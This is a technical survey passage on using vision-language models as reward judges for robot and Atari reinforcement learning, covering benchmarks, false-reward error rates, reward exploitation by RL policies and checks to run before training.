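*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates examples of failure by reversing successful videos partway through. A video might show a gripper closing on a cup and then play the last few frames in reverse, which looks like the gripper letting go. The progress labels fall as the video runs backwards, so the model learns that progress can be lost. Nair and colleagues had reversed whole recordings for a similar purpose. *ReWiND* also pairs videos with the wrong instructions and labels every frame of these zero.

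The training data consisted of about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the target environment, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data. A language model rephrased each target task's instruction five to ten times. On eight simulated tasks outside the training set, robots trained with the resulting rewards succeeded 79 per cent of the time, about twice as often as with the next-best method. On five tasks with a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success from 12 to 68 per cent.

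Even so, a person watched the real robot and signalled each success, which earned a bonus and ended the attempt. Zhang and colleagues considered replacing that person with a threshold on the progress score, but the range of scores varied too much between unfamiliar tasks. A score of 0.8 might mean "finished" for one instruction and "nearly there" for another. A model's scores can therefore be good enough to guide learning but too inconsistent to determine when a task is done.

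*RoboReward* (2026) creates examples of failure from videos of successful attempts. It either pairs a video with a different instruction that the video does not fulfil, or cuts the video short so that the robot has made only partial progress. The trained models grade each attempt from 1 to 5. When real robots learned from these grades, the 8-billion-parameter version led to more successes than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a much more general model from Google, but rewards from people still worked better.

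Real failures are harder to use because their progress is hard to label. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and picks it up again, the right progress label at each moment is debatable. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using comparisons. The model learns that a successful attempt was better than a failed attempt at the same task, so the failed attempt doesn't need a progress label.

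Robometer estimates progress and success at each frame of a video, and picks the better attempt from a pair of videos. Its training set contains over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people, and includes many failures. Each pair combines a success with a failure, a video of the right task with one of the wrong task, or a normal video with a rewound one. Robometer reduces every video to eight frames, because otherwise the model could learn to judge attempts by their length.

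Robometer's success labels took some human work. The last frame of a demonstration counts as "done" and all earlier frames as "not done", but operators often kept recording after the robot had finished, so Liang and colleagues checked ten recordings from each source to find out when the task actually ended. In their tests of robot learning, policies trained with Robometer had 2.4 to 4.5 times the success rate of the best alternative. However, Robometer's progress labels still come from elapsed time, so they increase even while a demonstrator pauses.

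### RoboStep: one model writes the reward and another checks the step

*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, late November 2026) proposed dropping the single score for a whole task. The system tracks the current step, rewards progress only within that step, and uses a vision-language model to decide when the step is complete.

Before training, a model they call Frame-VLM (GPT-5.5 in their tests) receives the task description and a list of the variables available in the simulator. It splits the task into ordered steps. To insert a peg into a hole, for example, the robot has to reach the peg, grasp it, align it and push it in. For each step, the model writes

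- a potential that measures progress within the step
- a reward for keeping up necessary conditions, such as a firm grasp
- a one-time bonus for completing the step
- a description of what the completed step looks like
- a rule that proposes when the step might be complete.

During training, the reward at each moment is

r = s · clip(γΦᵢ(new state) − Φᵢ(old state)) + Mᵢ(new state) + bonus + P

where i is the current step, s is a scale, Mᵢ rewards the necessary conditions, and P covers safety. The clip function limits how large the change in potential can be. Because of the clipping and the reward for conditions, the 1999 guarantee does not cover this formula, although it uses the same difference of potentials.

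When the proposing rule has held for a set number of time steps, a smaller model, Gate-VLM (Qwen3.5-9B), checks the pictures. It receives the description of the completed step, a picture from the start of the attempt, the current picture and sometimes a few recent ones. It outputs "success", "failure" or "unknown". The robot gets the bonus and moves to the next step only if the output is "success". The policy also receives the number of the current step, just as an agent with a reward machine receives the machine's state.

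Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks: 50 from Meta-World, 19 from another set of robot tasks called ManiSkill, and six from SoftGym, which involves cloth, rope and water.

| Source of reward | All 75 tasks | Meta-World | ManiSkill | SoftGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own reward | 67.0% | about 81.8% | 31.0% | 57.7% |
| RoboStep, simulator rules decide | 58.8% | 68.3% | 42.6% | 31.2% |
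| RoboStep, visual check | 49.0% | 53.5% | 40.3% | 38.3% |
| Best global progress score | 11.8% | 16.3% | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| Bonus for each completed subtask only | 11.8% | 16.5% | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Reward for finishing only | 8.8% | 7.5% | 3.2% | 37.2% |

The SoftGym figures measure task performance on that benchmark's own scale, so the overall averages mix two kinds of result. The model SOLE-R1 had the best progress score. RoboReward averaged 8.1 per cent and Robometer 4.4 per cent.

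The visual check did better than the rules on SoftGym, most clearly on tasks with water, where it scored 51.9 per cent compared with 39.5 per cent for the rules. This fits the expectation that images are most useful when a condition is hard to express in code.

### What the compared methods could use

Details in Zhang and colleagues' appendix weaken their conclusion, which is roughly that models should be used to judge whether a subtask is complete, but not how far it has progressed. The large gap between RoboStep and the progress scores seems to support that conclusion.

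All the policies had the same inputs, including object positions from the simulator and the current step number, and the same learning algorithm and amount of training. But the progress models calculated their rewards from images alone, while RoboStep's reward within each step used exact positions, distances and grasps from the simulator. Frame-VLM could also repair the reward, in up to five rounds, if a policy stayed below 50 per cent success on validation tests.

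In the bonus-only row, the agent received a bonus for each completed subtask and no reward in between. It averaged 11.8 per cent, the same as the best progress score, so detecting when a subtask was complete helped little without rewards along the way. The comparison therefore leaves open which kind of judgement works better when images are the only source of reward.

In these simulated experiments, the visual check could only confirm steps that a simulator rule had already proposed, so a step counted as done only if it passed both. The rule probably did much of the screening, because in a separate test on two tasks, Gate-VLM wrongly accepted about four in five unfinished steps.

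The best evidence for tracking steps comes from a different experiment on 18 of the tasks. Every version had access to the same simulator variables, and simulator rules decided when each step was complete. Policies averaged 67.8 per cent with only the current step's reward active, plus the bonuses, and 42.8 per cent with the rewards for all steps active at once and no bonuses. When the policies no longer received the step number, these averages fell to 46.9 and 40.2 per cent respectively. Tracking the current step clearly helps, and giving the step number to the policy matters as much as using it in the reward.

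A visual check can also detect when a completed step has been undone. In four tasks, Zhang and colleagues made the robot lose its object or moved the target after the robot had completed a step. Gate-VLM compared the current image with one from before the disturbance and could return the system to an earlier step. The robot recovered in 76.0 per cent of 200 attempts, compared with 1.5 per cent when the step number could only go up. Using the correct step from the simulator raised the rate only to 76.5 per cent. The policies recovered without having practised it, so they already had the necessary skills and lacked only the right step number.

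They also tried the check on a real robot arm, with policies trained in simulated copies of four real scenes. Gate-VLM updated the step number from camera images at regular intervals. The policies succeeded in 25.0 per cent of trials with the step number and 16.7 per cent without it. The reward still came from simulation, where the exact variables were available.

### When to call the model

Without a simulator rule to indicate when to check a subtask, the simplest option is to call the model at regular intervals. On ten Meta-World tasks, RoboStep reached 12.7 per cent success with a call every 16 time steps, 23.6 per cent with one every 64 and 31.4 per cent with one every 128. It reached 92.2 per cent on the same tasks when simulator rules were used to decide whether a subtask was done. On five ManiSkill tasks, RoboStep did best with calls every 16 steps, and on three SoftGym tasks the interval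 made little difference.

Calling the model more often can do harm because each call is another chance to accept an unfinished step. Suppose the model wrongly accepts 2 per cent of frames that show an unfinished step, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false reward is then about 10 per cent after five such frames and about 64 per cent after 50.

False acceptances also do more damage than false rejections. RoboStep replaced Gate-VLM with a simulated judge on three tasks and set the judge's error rates. Policies succeeded 94.0 per cent of the time when the judge made no errors, 66.0 per cent when it rejected 30 per cent of completed steps, and 21.8 per cent when it accepted 30 per cent of unfinished steps. A false rejection delays the agent somewhat, since the system can ask again, but a false acceptance gives the agent the bonus and leaves it working on a step it isn't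 ready for.

Another possibility is to call the model only when the picture has changed enough since the last call. RoboStep includes a formula for this but no test of it. In Montezuma's Revenge the skull moves constantly, so the comparison would have to ignore small movements.

### How many frames, and at what cost

A single frame takes little compute to process and is sometimes enough, but it can't show whether the agent caused a change or found things that way. Comparing a frame from the start with the current one is enough to detect many changes of state. Longer sequences help when an object is hidden at the end or the order of events matters. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories, Chen gave RoboJev either the final frame alone or ten frames plus the last view from any other cameras. Its chance of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure was 78 per cent with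 the single frame and 89 per cent with the larger set.

With the larger set, RoboJev takes 0.26 seconds per verdict on one H100 processor, which costs about $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts, not counting image preparation. At that rate, judging every frame of a 10-million-frame Atari run would cost about $1,900 and take 30 days if the calls ran one after another. Making one call every 60 frames would reduce this to about $32 and 12 hours.

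To check more often, a designer can distil the large model by training a small classifier to reproduce its labels. RoboJev was trained partly this way, with larger models labelling 10,216 of its training episodes. Chen kept a label only when two of those models assigned it with high confidence and a third, if it had also labelled the episode, agreed.

For the key, a large vision-language model could label several thousand pairs of frames, and a small network could learn from those labels and run inside the game. This would be the Montezuma agent's design with the vision-language model replacing the template matcher, except that the frames should come from the agent's own play. The large model would have to label new frames as the agent reaches new situations.

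### A question for "has the key"

A good question describes a visible result and rules out similar-looking ones. For example, the instructions for Gate-VLM require the model to reject cases with the wrong object, or where the robot moved instead of the object, and not to guess at distances or forces that a picture can't show.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the key disappears from the room when the player takes it, and a small key appears among the player's items at the top of the screen. The question could therefore be:

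> Picture 1 shows the game at the start of the attempt, and picture 2 shows it now. Does the player now have the key? Answer "success" only if picture 2 shows a key among the items at the top of the screen and picture 1 does not. A player standing or jumping next to a hanging key does not have it. If you cannot make out the items, answer "unknown". Otherwise, answer "failure".

The most misleading frame comes just before the player takes the key. The player is in mid-jump, almost touching it, and the frame looks like an illustration of "the player gets the key". A moment later the key has gone from the room and the player is alone on the platform, so the image's similarity to that sentence may even fall at the moment of success. The only positive sign is the small picture at the top, which nearly vanishes in the shrunken image that Atari agents usually train on, so the model should get the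 full-size screen.

A later frame could cause the opposite error. When the player opens a door with the key, the key disappears from the items too, and the screen looks as if the player had never taken it. The reward machine avoids this error by recording the step as complete the first time.

The warning about the skull is harder to check this way. The player keeps the key until using it to open a door, so a check every second or so will find it. But contact with the skull lasts only a moment before the player dies, so the same check could miss it.

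## Finding and limiting false rewards

A vision-language model applied to one frame in 60 still makes about 167,000 judgements during a 10-million-frame Atari run. Even a very accurate model will therefore sometimes give a false reward for getting the key while the key is still hanging in the room.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a completion test wrongly fires on a fraction p of the steps at which the subtask isn't done, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false reward in an episode of n steps is

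1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the test has a 1 per cent chance of giving a false reward at each step, about 99 per cent of 500-step episodes contain at least one. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, about 39 per cent do. To keep the figure below 5 per cent, the test must be wrong no more than about once in 10,000 steps.

Early in training, the agent earns very few true rewards, so these errors can outnumber them. If an untrained agent gets the key in one episode out of 100, a test with an error rate of 0.1 per cent gives a false reward in about 39 of those 100 episodes and a true one in at most one, so almost all the rewards the agent learns from are false.

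Requiring three positives in a row helps much less than it would if errors were independent, because consecutive frames are almost the same picture and a model that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next. If errors were independent and occurred on 1 per cent of steps, three particular steps in a row would all be wrong one time in a million, and only about 0.05 per cent of episodes would contain such a run. Suppose instead that the test is still wrong on 1 per cent of steps overall, but each error has a 90 per cent chance of repeating on the next step. Errors then come in bursts of ten steps on average, and about 40 per cent of episodes contain at least one burst. Requiring three positives in a row only reduces the share of episodes with a false reward to about a third.

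A picture from another camera, or from a few seconds later, adds more information than the next frame. A system that tracks the probability that a step is done, instead of counting positive results, also has to account for repeated errors.

Training makes false rewards more frequent, because the agent repeats whatever earned it a reward. Suppose the test wrongly gives a reward when the player stands directly below the key. A random policy may get there in one episode out of 50, but an agent that has found the reward will go there in nearly every episode. An error rate measured on random or human play is therefore a poor guide to the rate during training.

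### Rewards that did worse than curiosity

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024, revised 2025), Huang, Liu and colleagues tested how much harm such errors do. They trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge, in a MiniGrid task of touching objects in a given order, and in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agents worked through a list of written instructions and earned reward when CLIP, fine-tuned on each game, scored their play as similar to the current instruction. One version of the reward used only the latest frame, and another used several.

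For comparison, other agents received no instructions and used a curiosity method called DEIR, which gave them extra reward for reaching unfamiliar observations. The scores below combine the success rates on all the instructions for a game and are comparable only within a column.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
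| Similarity, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Similarity, several frames, plus curiosity | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In MiniGrid and Crafter, agents with the similarity reward did worse than agents with no extra reward. Adding curiosity helped, but in both games these agents still did much worse than agents with curiosity alone. The Crafter result is partly due to the instructions, because a fixed list of steps to a diamond doesn't cover events like a zombie attack.

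The researchers mapped where agents earned rewards in Montezuma's Revenge. When the goal was to take the key and leave the room, agents collected reward over large areas and even for falling off a ledge.

To find out why, Huang and colleagues took recordings that matched their instructions and altered one or the other so that they no longer matched. They

- played the recording backwards
- negated the instruction, as in "do not" or "avoid"
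- joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order on one side
- joined two pairs in the same way, then cut one part from either the recording or the instruction.

The altered pairs still got high similarity scores, although the fine-tuning had included similar pairs as counterexamples. The failure on negation is the most serious for "watch out for the skull", because a model that scores "avoid the skull" much like "touch the skull" could reward the agent for touching it.

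The false rewards were not obvious from the usual accuracy figures. On held-out pairs from Crafter, 98 per cent of the matches that one model reported were correct, and it found 97 per cent of the true matches. The published F1 score, which combines these two figures, is 0.85 but should be about 0.98, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. If a fifth of the test pairs were true matches, the model wrongly accepted about 0.5 per cent of the non-matches. At that rate, 92 per cent of 500-step episodes would contain at least one false reward, even if the agent's own frames were as easy to judge as the test pairs.

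### False rewards against missed ones

Real models make both kinds of error at once, so Huang and colleagues also built simulated judges that read the player's position from the game. They tested these judges on the first three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, with a curiosity bonus.

| Reward | Episodes that reached the exit | Speed of learning (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity alone | 100% | 0.550 |
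| Curiosity and a perfect judge | 100% | 0.608 |
| Curiosity and a judge that also gives small rewards near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Curiosity and a judge that ignores the order of the steps | 16.7% | 0.051 |

An agent with curiosity alone gets the same rewards as one whose judge misses every completion, and it did much better than the agents with false rewards. The agents whose judge ignored the order of the instructions kept pursuing the reward for the last one, "walk left to the door", without the key that opens the door.

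Even a perfect judge can hinder learning if the steps are poor. With a perfect judge and no curiosity bonus, agents always reached the exit, but their learning speed was only 0.287. Agents with the bonus had found a shortcut straight to the rope that skipped the ladder and conveyor belt in the written route.

In another test, the researchers compared a judge that missed x per cent of the rewarded states with one that gave a small false reward in x per cent of the map. The false rewards did more damage, but the comparison isn't quite even, because x per cent of a map covers many more places than x per cent of a few subgoals.

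RoboStep's simulated judges, which had matching error rates of 30 per cent, are better evidence for the same conclusion. However, Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that early false positives had helped their agent. Huang and colleagues accept that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help exploration, and that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm from false rewards.

### The theoretical argument and its gaps

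In theory, rewarded subtasks speed up learning by shortening the search between rewards. Without a reward, learning resembles a random walk through the policy's possible settings, which needs about D² steps to cover a distance D. Splitting that distance into nine equal subtasks reduces the total to 9 × (D/9)² = D²/9 steps, making the search up to nine times faster. This assumes that the subtasks lie roughly on the way to a good policy.

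To analyze the effect of errors, Huang and colleagues treat the extra reward as an estimate h(s) of the discounted future reward from state s. The true value under the best policy is V*(s), which equals γᵏ if finishing the task earns 1 and the goal is k steps away. Suppose a false reward makes the goal seem 100 steps away when it is 200. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, h is 0.37 and V* is 0.13.

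They then use an existing result on how far a policy π falls short of the best one from the starting state s₀:

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = regret + bias.

Regret is the part caused by imperfect learning in the game with the added reward. Bias comes from the added reward itself, and it is at most a constant times A + B, where

- A is the discounted sum of V*(s) − h(s) along the best policy's path
- B is the discounted sum of h(s) − Ṽ*(s) along the agent's own path, with Ṽ* the best achievable value in the game with the added reward.

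B can't be positive if h is pessimistic, which means that in every state s the best action satisfies

r + γ × (expected h of the next state) ≥ h(s).

A missed reward increases A, but never above the value A has with no extra reward. A false reward can make B positive, and because B depends on the states the agent visits, it can keep growing as the agent returns to overrated states.

The argument holds only if each instruction corresponds to definite goal states, so it doesn't cover instructions like "watch out for the skull". It also gives only an upper limit on the shortfall, and a higher limit doesn't prove that agents learn more slowly.

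The proof also wrongly equates "h never overestimates" with "h is pessimistic". Suppose h is exactly right except at one state on the only route to the goal, where it wrongly drops to zero. The inequality then fails at the state just before it, even though h never overestimates. A missed reward can therefore make B positive too. The researchers had already withdrawn an earlier proof after a reviewer found problems with it, so the claim that false rewards do more harm is supported mainly by the experiments.

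### Paying once, and less for a test that fires too often

In the original design, the agent earned a small similarity reward at every step until its total for the current instruction reached a cap of 2.0, and then the next instruction began. An agent whose behavior loosely matched an instruction for long enough could therefore advance to the next one without carrying it out.

Huang and colleagues replaced this with a reward called BiMI, which the agent gets once, when the similarity passes a threshold, and then moves on. They set the threshold so that 90 per cent of known true matches pass. This limits how many completions the test misses, but not how many false ones it accepts.

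BiMI then reduces the reward for instructions that seem to succeed all the time:

reward = max(1 − f, 0) if the test fires, and 0 otherwise,

where f is the fraction of steps on which the test fired for this instruction under the previous version of the policy. If the test for "climb down the ladder" fired on 2 per cent of steps, the reward is 0.98. If it fired on 60 per cent, which probably means that it is reacting to something other than climbing, the reward drops to 0.40.

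With the latest-frame model, BiMI raised the MiniGrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 and the Montezuma score from 0.142 to 0.162, but lowered the Crafter score from 9.4 to 8.0. In Crafter, the agent has to drink repeatedly to stay alive, and BiMI treats that repetition as a sign of a faulty test. The single reward without the reduction raised the Crafter score to 10.7.

BiMI alone did worse than curiosity alone in all three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the two together scored 0.267, about 50 per cent more than curiosity alone. In MiniGrid they scored 57.7, only slightly more than curiosity alone. In Crafter they scored 11.0, still far below the 19.7 that curiosity scored alone.

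Some of these weaknesses come from the models used at the time. CLIP's embeddings preserve little about word order or negation. The model was trained on ordinary images rather than cartoon-like game screens, and fine-tuning it on Montezuma's Revenge used only about 300 examples. A current vision-language model reads the words "do not" and receives the frames in order, so it may not fail the same tests. But its errors can still repeat from frame to frame, and an agent can still learn to seek them out.

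### What newer judges miss

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models judge whether a robot attempt succeeded. It used 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, and most of the failures happened naturally. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

The models did well when the answer depended on which object had moved but badly when it depended on contact, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to answer "success", and longer reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the picture to the part that settled the question raised the best model's accuracy by about two points. In Montezuma's Revenge, that would mean showing the model an enlarged view of the player's items.

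A reward has to do more than judge finished attempts. In November 2026, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind Robometer) introduced RRM-Bench-1K, which also tests whether a score falls when progress is lost. The benchmark has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, filmed by up to three cameras. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved and when it was undone, and whether each camera showed enough to judge the task. The 27 evaluators included specialised reward models and general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

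The best evaluators ranked whole attempts well enough to select training recordings. When several attempts at one task differed in completeness, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt in at least three quarters of cases, compared with fewer than half for a random choice. The tenth of attempts that Robometer or RoboReward ranked highest contained about twice the usual share of full successes.

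No evaluator reliably detected lost progress. The researchers compared frames one second apart and checked whether the score moved in the right direction whenever the true state of the task changed.

| Evaluator | Share of true falls it caught | Share of reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two frames at a time | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 24% | 70% |
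| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (4B), several cameras | 57% | 22% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward (4B) | 4% | 21% |

RoboReward was useful for ranking attempts but caught almost no falls, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the whole shelf. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine evaluators for this video. Five scores dropped when the shelf fell, but two ended higher than they had been before the fall.

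A wrong placement is harder to detect than a drop because the robot still grasps the object, carries it and sets it down neatly, which looks like progress. General-purpose models reported a loss of progress hardly more often after a wrong placement than at any other time. Some specialised models did better, but each missed at least half of these losses. In the tests for missing effects and broken instructions, VLAC-8B and TOPReward scored at least half of the failed attempts as high as a typical success. Robometer and GPT-6.1 Sol scored few of them that high.

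Hiding the decisive view made nearly every evaluator less accurate, and none of the tested set-ups could report that the evidence was insufficient. Most models that compared two frames at a time still reported progress when the camera showed none of the task. These results are a reason to offer an answer such as "unknown", as RoboStep does, and to check that the model uses it.

### A perfect score for a clock

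Developers often test progress scores by measuring their correlation with elapsed time in successful recordings. Liang and colleagues included a control that ignored the video and reported only elapsed time. It scored 1.000, higher than every real evaluator, but detected no falls.

Among the real evaluators, RoboReward had a high correlation of 0.81 even though it missed nearly all lost progress. On most attempts that went backwards at some point or ended unfinished, nearly two thirds of the evaluators tracked elapsed time more closely than the true state of the task.

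Ma and colleagues shuffled the frames for GVL, which stops a model from scoring them by counting. But a good correlation still doesn't show that the score would fall when progress is lost.

### The same attempt in different words

A person might ask for the key in dozens of ways, and the reward shouldn't depend on the wording. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 checked paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per recording. The paraphrases changed single words, changed the grammar, or switched between describing the action and describing the goal.

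Rewording alone could change the verdict on identical behaviour from failure to success. The problem was widespread among commercial and open models, and grew as the paraphrase differed more from the original. Neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. *GridWM-Judge* found the same problem in MiniGrid, where the verdict could also change with the order of the evidence or the way the game was drawn.

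Models trained specifically as reward models were much more consistent under rewording, but not necessarily more accurate, since a model can give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase. On FailBench, the specialised RoboReward-8B scored only 0.62, well below the best general-purpose models.

A system that accepts free-form descriptions is safer if it turns the person's sentence into one fixed question for each step, and if that question is tested before training. The person can then write anything, but the judge always gets the same words. The designer can also ask the judge several paraphrases of the question and withhold the reward when the answers disagree. This catches errors that depend on the wording, but not errors that occur with every paraphrase.

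### When success and failure rise together

A rising success rate during training does not always mean that a reward is sound, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack*. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained one policy in simulation on Robometer's estimate of the chance of success, and another on the simulator's own record of success. They then ran both policies on a real robot.

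| Source of reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with other objects put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With Robometer as the reward, the robot opened the correct drawer more often, but also the wrong one. The success rate alone would have shown steady improvement. Training on RoboReward-8B had the same effect.

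The usual accuracy check missed it as well. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. But most failures were attempts in which the robot achieved little, and these are easy to recognise. Wrong-drawer attempts made up 17 per cent of the failures, and against those Robometer was right only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is the weighted average

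0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85,

so the easy failures hide the hard ones.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards a policy but penalises it for moving far from where it started. The best policy under these conditions gives each possible attempt a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × e^(reward/β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. When training changes the policy only slightly, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts.

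Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt scored the average for its type and β were 0.5, training would raise the share of successes from 17 to 30 per cent and the share of wrong-drawer attempts from 14 to 23 per cent. Wrong-drawer attempts would become more common, even though they score slightly below successes, because they score well above failures in which the agent does little.

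This suggests a check that needs no training. Researchers can run the starting policy, have a person or the simulator label each attempt, and compare the average reward for each type of failure with the average for the attempts it could replace during training. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer attempt could replace any other attempt. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube rather than a decoy. The policy chose between the cubes by position, so the right comparison was between wrong stacks and correct ones.

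The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. In one arrangement of the cubes, it predicted that wrong stacks would increase, and they rose from 20 to 69 per cent. In two others it predicted no increase, and the wrong stacks disappeared. The check used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

The last row of the table shows a fix. After each attempt, the researchers returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again and used Robometer to score them. A robot that had opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction didn't name, then appeared to have done nothing. On the stacking task, this eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19 to 82 per cent.

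The repair requires a simulator in which objects can be moved back. It also wouldn't fix an error about the named object, such as mistaking a jump next to the key for taking it. A simpler rule cancelled the reward whenever any other object moved. It failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

### A test to run before training

These results suggest testing a judge on the attempts it will actually see, along with cases chosen to mislead it. For the question "Does the player now have the key?", the deliberate cases could be these:

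| Case | What the judge sees | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | The player jumps beside the key and falls | "Failure" |
| Wrong object | The player's items include something other than a key | "Failure" |
| Rewording | The same pictures, with "grabbed the key" or "is carrying the key" | Same answer each time |
| Negation | The same pictures, with "does not have the key" | Opposite answer |
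| Reversed order | The earlier picture shows the key among the items, the later one doesn't | "Failure" |
| Undone step | The player has used the key on a door | "Failure", while the reward machine keeps the step as done |
| Hidden view | A black bar covers the player's items | "Unknown" |

The designer needs to test the warning on separate recordings, including some in which the player touches the skull between two scheduled checks. If the judge misses those touches, the designer has to check more often or use the loss of a life as a signal.

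The ordinary cases should come from the policy about to be trained. Someone watches its attempts, labels them by type of failure and compares the average reward for each type, as Luo and colleagues did. For an untrained Montezuma agent, the types might include falling off a ledge, touching the skull and reaching the last ladder without taking the key. An untrained agent will rarely reach the key, so the designer should repeat the check with a partly trained policy.

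Counting whole episodes is better than counting single frames, because neighbouring frames repeat the same errors. If 60 independent episodes contain no false reward, the true share of episodes with a false reward is probably below 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing the same thing frame by frame would require about 30,000 independent, error-free frames. The bound applies only to the policy that produced the episodes, so it stops being valid as the agent learns.

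During training, the designer therefore needs a measure of true success that isn't used to set the reward or choose the questions. Montezuma's Revenge awards points for the key only when the player takes it, so a separate log of those points can show whether the agent completed that step. For steps without points, a person can review a random sample of episodes at regular intervals, including some in which the judge gave no reward. The designer should count each type of failure separately, because the drawer robot's success rate rose while it was also learning to open the wrong drawer.

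Suppose the judge reports the key in 60 per cent of episodes but the log shows it in only 20 per cent. Then at least two thirds of the rewarded episodes received a false reward. The designer should stop the run, add the misleading frames to the test set and correct the question or the judge. Training should then restart from a policy saved before the two rates diverged, because the current policy has learned to exploit the judge's mistake.

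## A worked case from sentence to trained policy

*ARM-FM* has a language model write both a reward machine and its test code, but it needs an environment whose variables the code can read. *RM-VLM* keeps the reward machine and replaces the test code with a vision-language model that looks at images. It also measures how often that model is wrong, so we can trace a mistake from an image to the policy.

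### Twelve commands in three small worlds

The researchers, at Imperial College London, wrote four commands for each of three environments:

- GeoGrid is an 8 × 8 grid with a triangle and a circle in each of three colours. In one task the agent has to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order, "but always avoid triangles".
- OGBench-Scene has a simulated robot arm, a drawer, a window, a cube and two buttons that lock the drawer and the window. One command is "Open both the drawer and the window."
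- MiniWorld-Pickup is a 3D room with three boxes and three balls, shown from the agent's own viewpoint. One command is "Pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball, in that order."

### From commands to machines

One open model, Gemma-4-31B, does all the language and vision work. It first reads the four commands for an environment and a description of the scene, then writes one list of propositions for all four commands. Because the tasks share this list, the model has to label each picture only once.

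It then writes a machine for each command. If a command has independent parts, the model writes a small machine for each part and a program combines them. Under the rules in the prompt, the machine for opening the drawer looks roughly like this:

| Machine state | Condition | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | the drawer is unlocked | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | the drawer is open | done | 1 |
| u₁ | the drawer is locked again | u₀ | 0 |
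| done | the drawer is closed again | u₁ | −1 |

The last row stops the agent from earning the reward repeatedly by opening and closing the drawer.

The command doesn't mention a lock, but the model can add an unlocking step because the researchers supplied a list of physical constraints, including that a locked drawer won't open. The model also needs the proposition "unlocked", which is on the shared list because a different command says "re-engage both locks". The researchers tell the model not to invent propositions for preconditions that no command mentions.

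They repeated the process ten times per command. The generated propositions always covered what the commands required, and 114 of the 120 generated machines were equivalent to ones written by experts. The other six were malformed, for example because the same event could lead to two different states. When given the experts' propositions, the model got all 120 right. But when it had to write one machine for a whole command, it failed all 30 attempts at the three robot commands whose steps can happen in several orders.

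### Labels from pictures

The model labels the recordings by answering one question at a time, such as "Is the drawer open?" It receives the frames of a recording, plus one example picture where the answer is yes and one where it is no. For the robot, the researchers gave it every tenth frame and filled in the labels for the frames between. A small network then learns to copy the labels, because calling the large model at every step would be too slow.

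On the grid, 99.6 per cent of the model's labels were correct. On the robot pictures, it was right at least 97 per cent of the time about the locks and the cube, but only 74.6 per cent of the time about whether the drawer was open and 59.0 per cent of the time about whether the window was fully open. The window was fully open in 36.1 per cent of the frames, so always answering "no" would have been right 63.9 per cent of the time.

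A single picture can't show the event of picking up an object, so in the 3D room the researchers showed the model the whole recording and asked at which frame each object disappeared. A program then moved each answer to the nearest pickup action within four frames.

### A probability for each machine state

If the system trusts every label, one false "drawer open" moves the machine to "done" and gives the agent the full reward. *RM-VLM* instead keeps a belief, which is a probability for each machine state. After each label, the new belief in state u′ is proportional to

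Σ belief(u) × P(L | u) × P(label | L),

where the sum covers every earlier state u and every set L of true propositions that would move the machine from u to u′. P(L | u) is the prior, the chance that those propositions hold when the machine is in state u. P(label | L) comes from the vision-language model's error rates.

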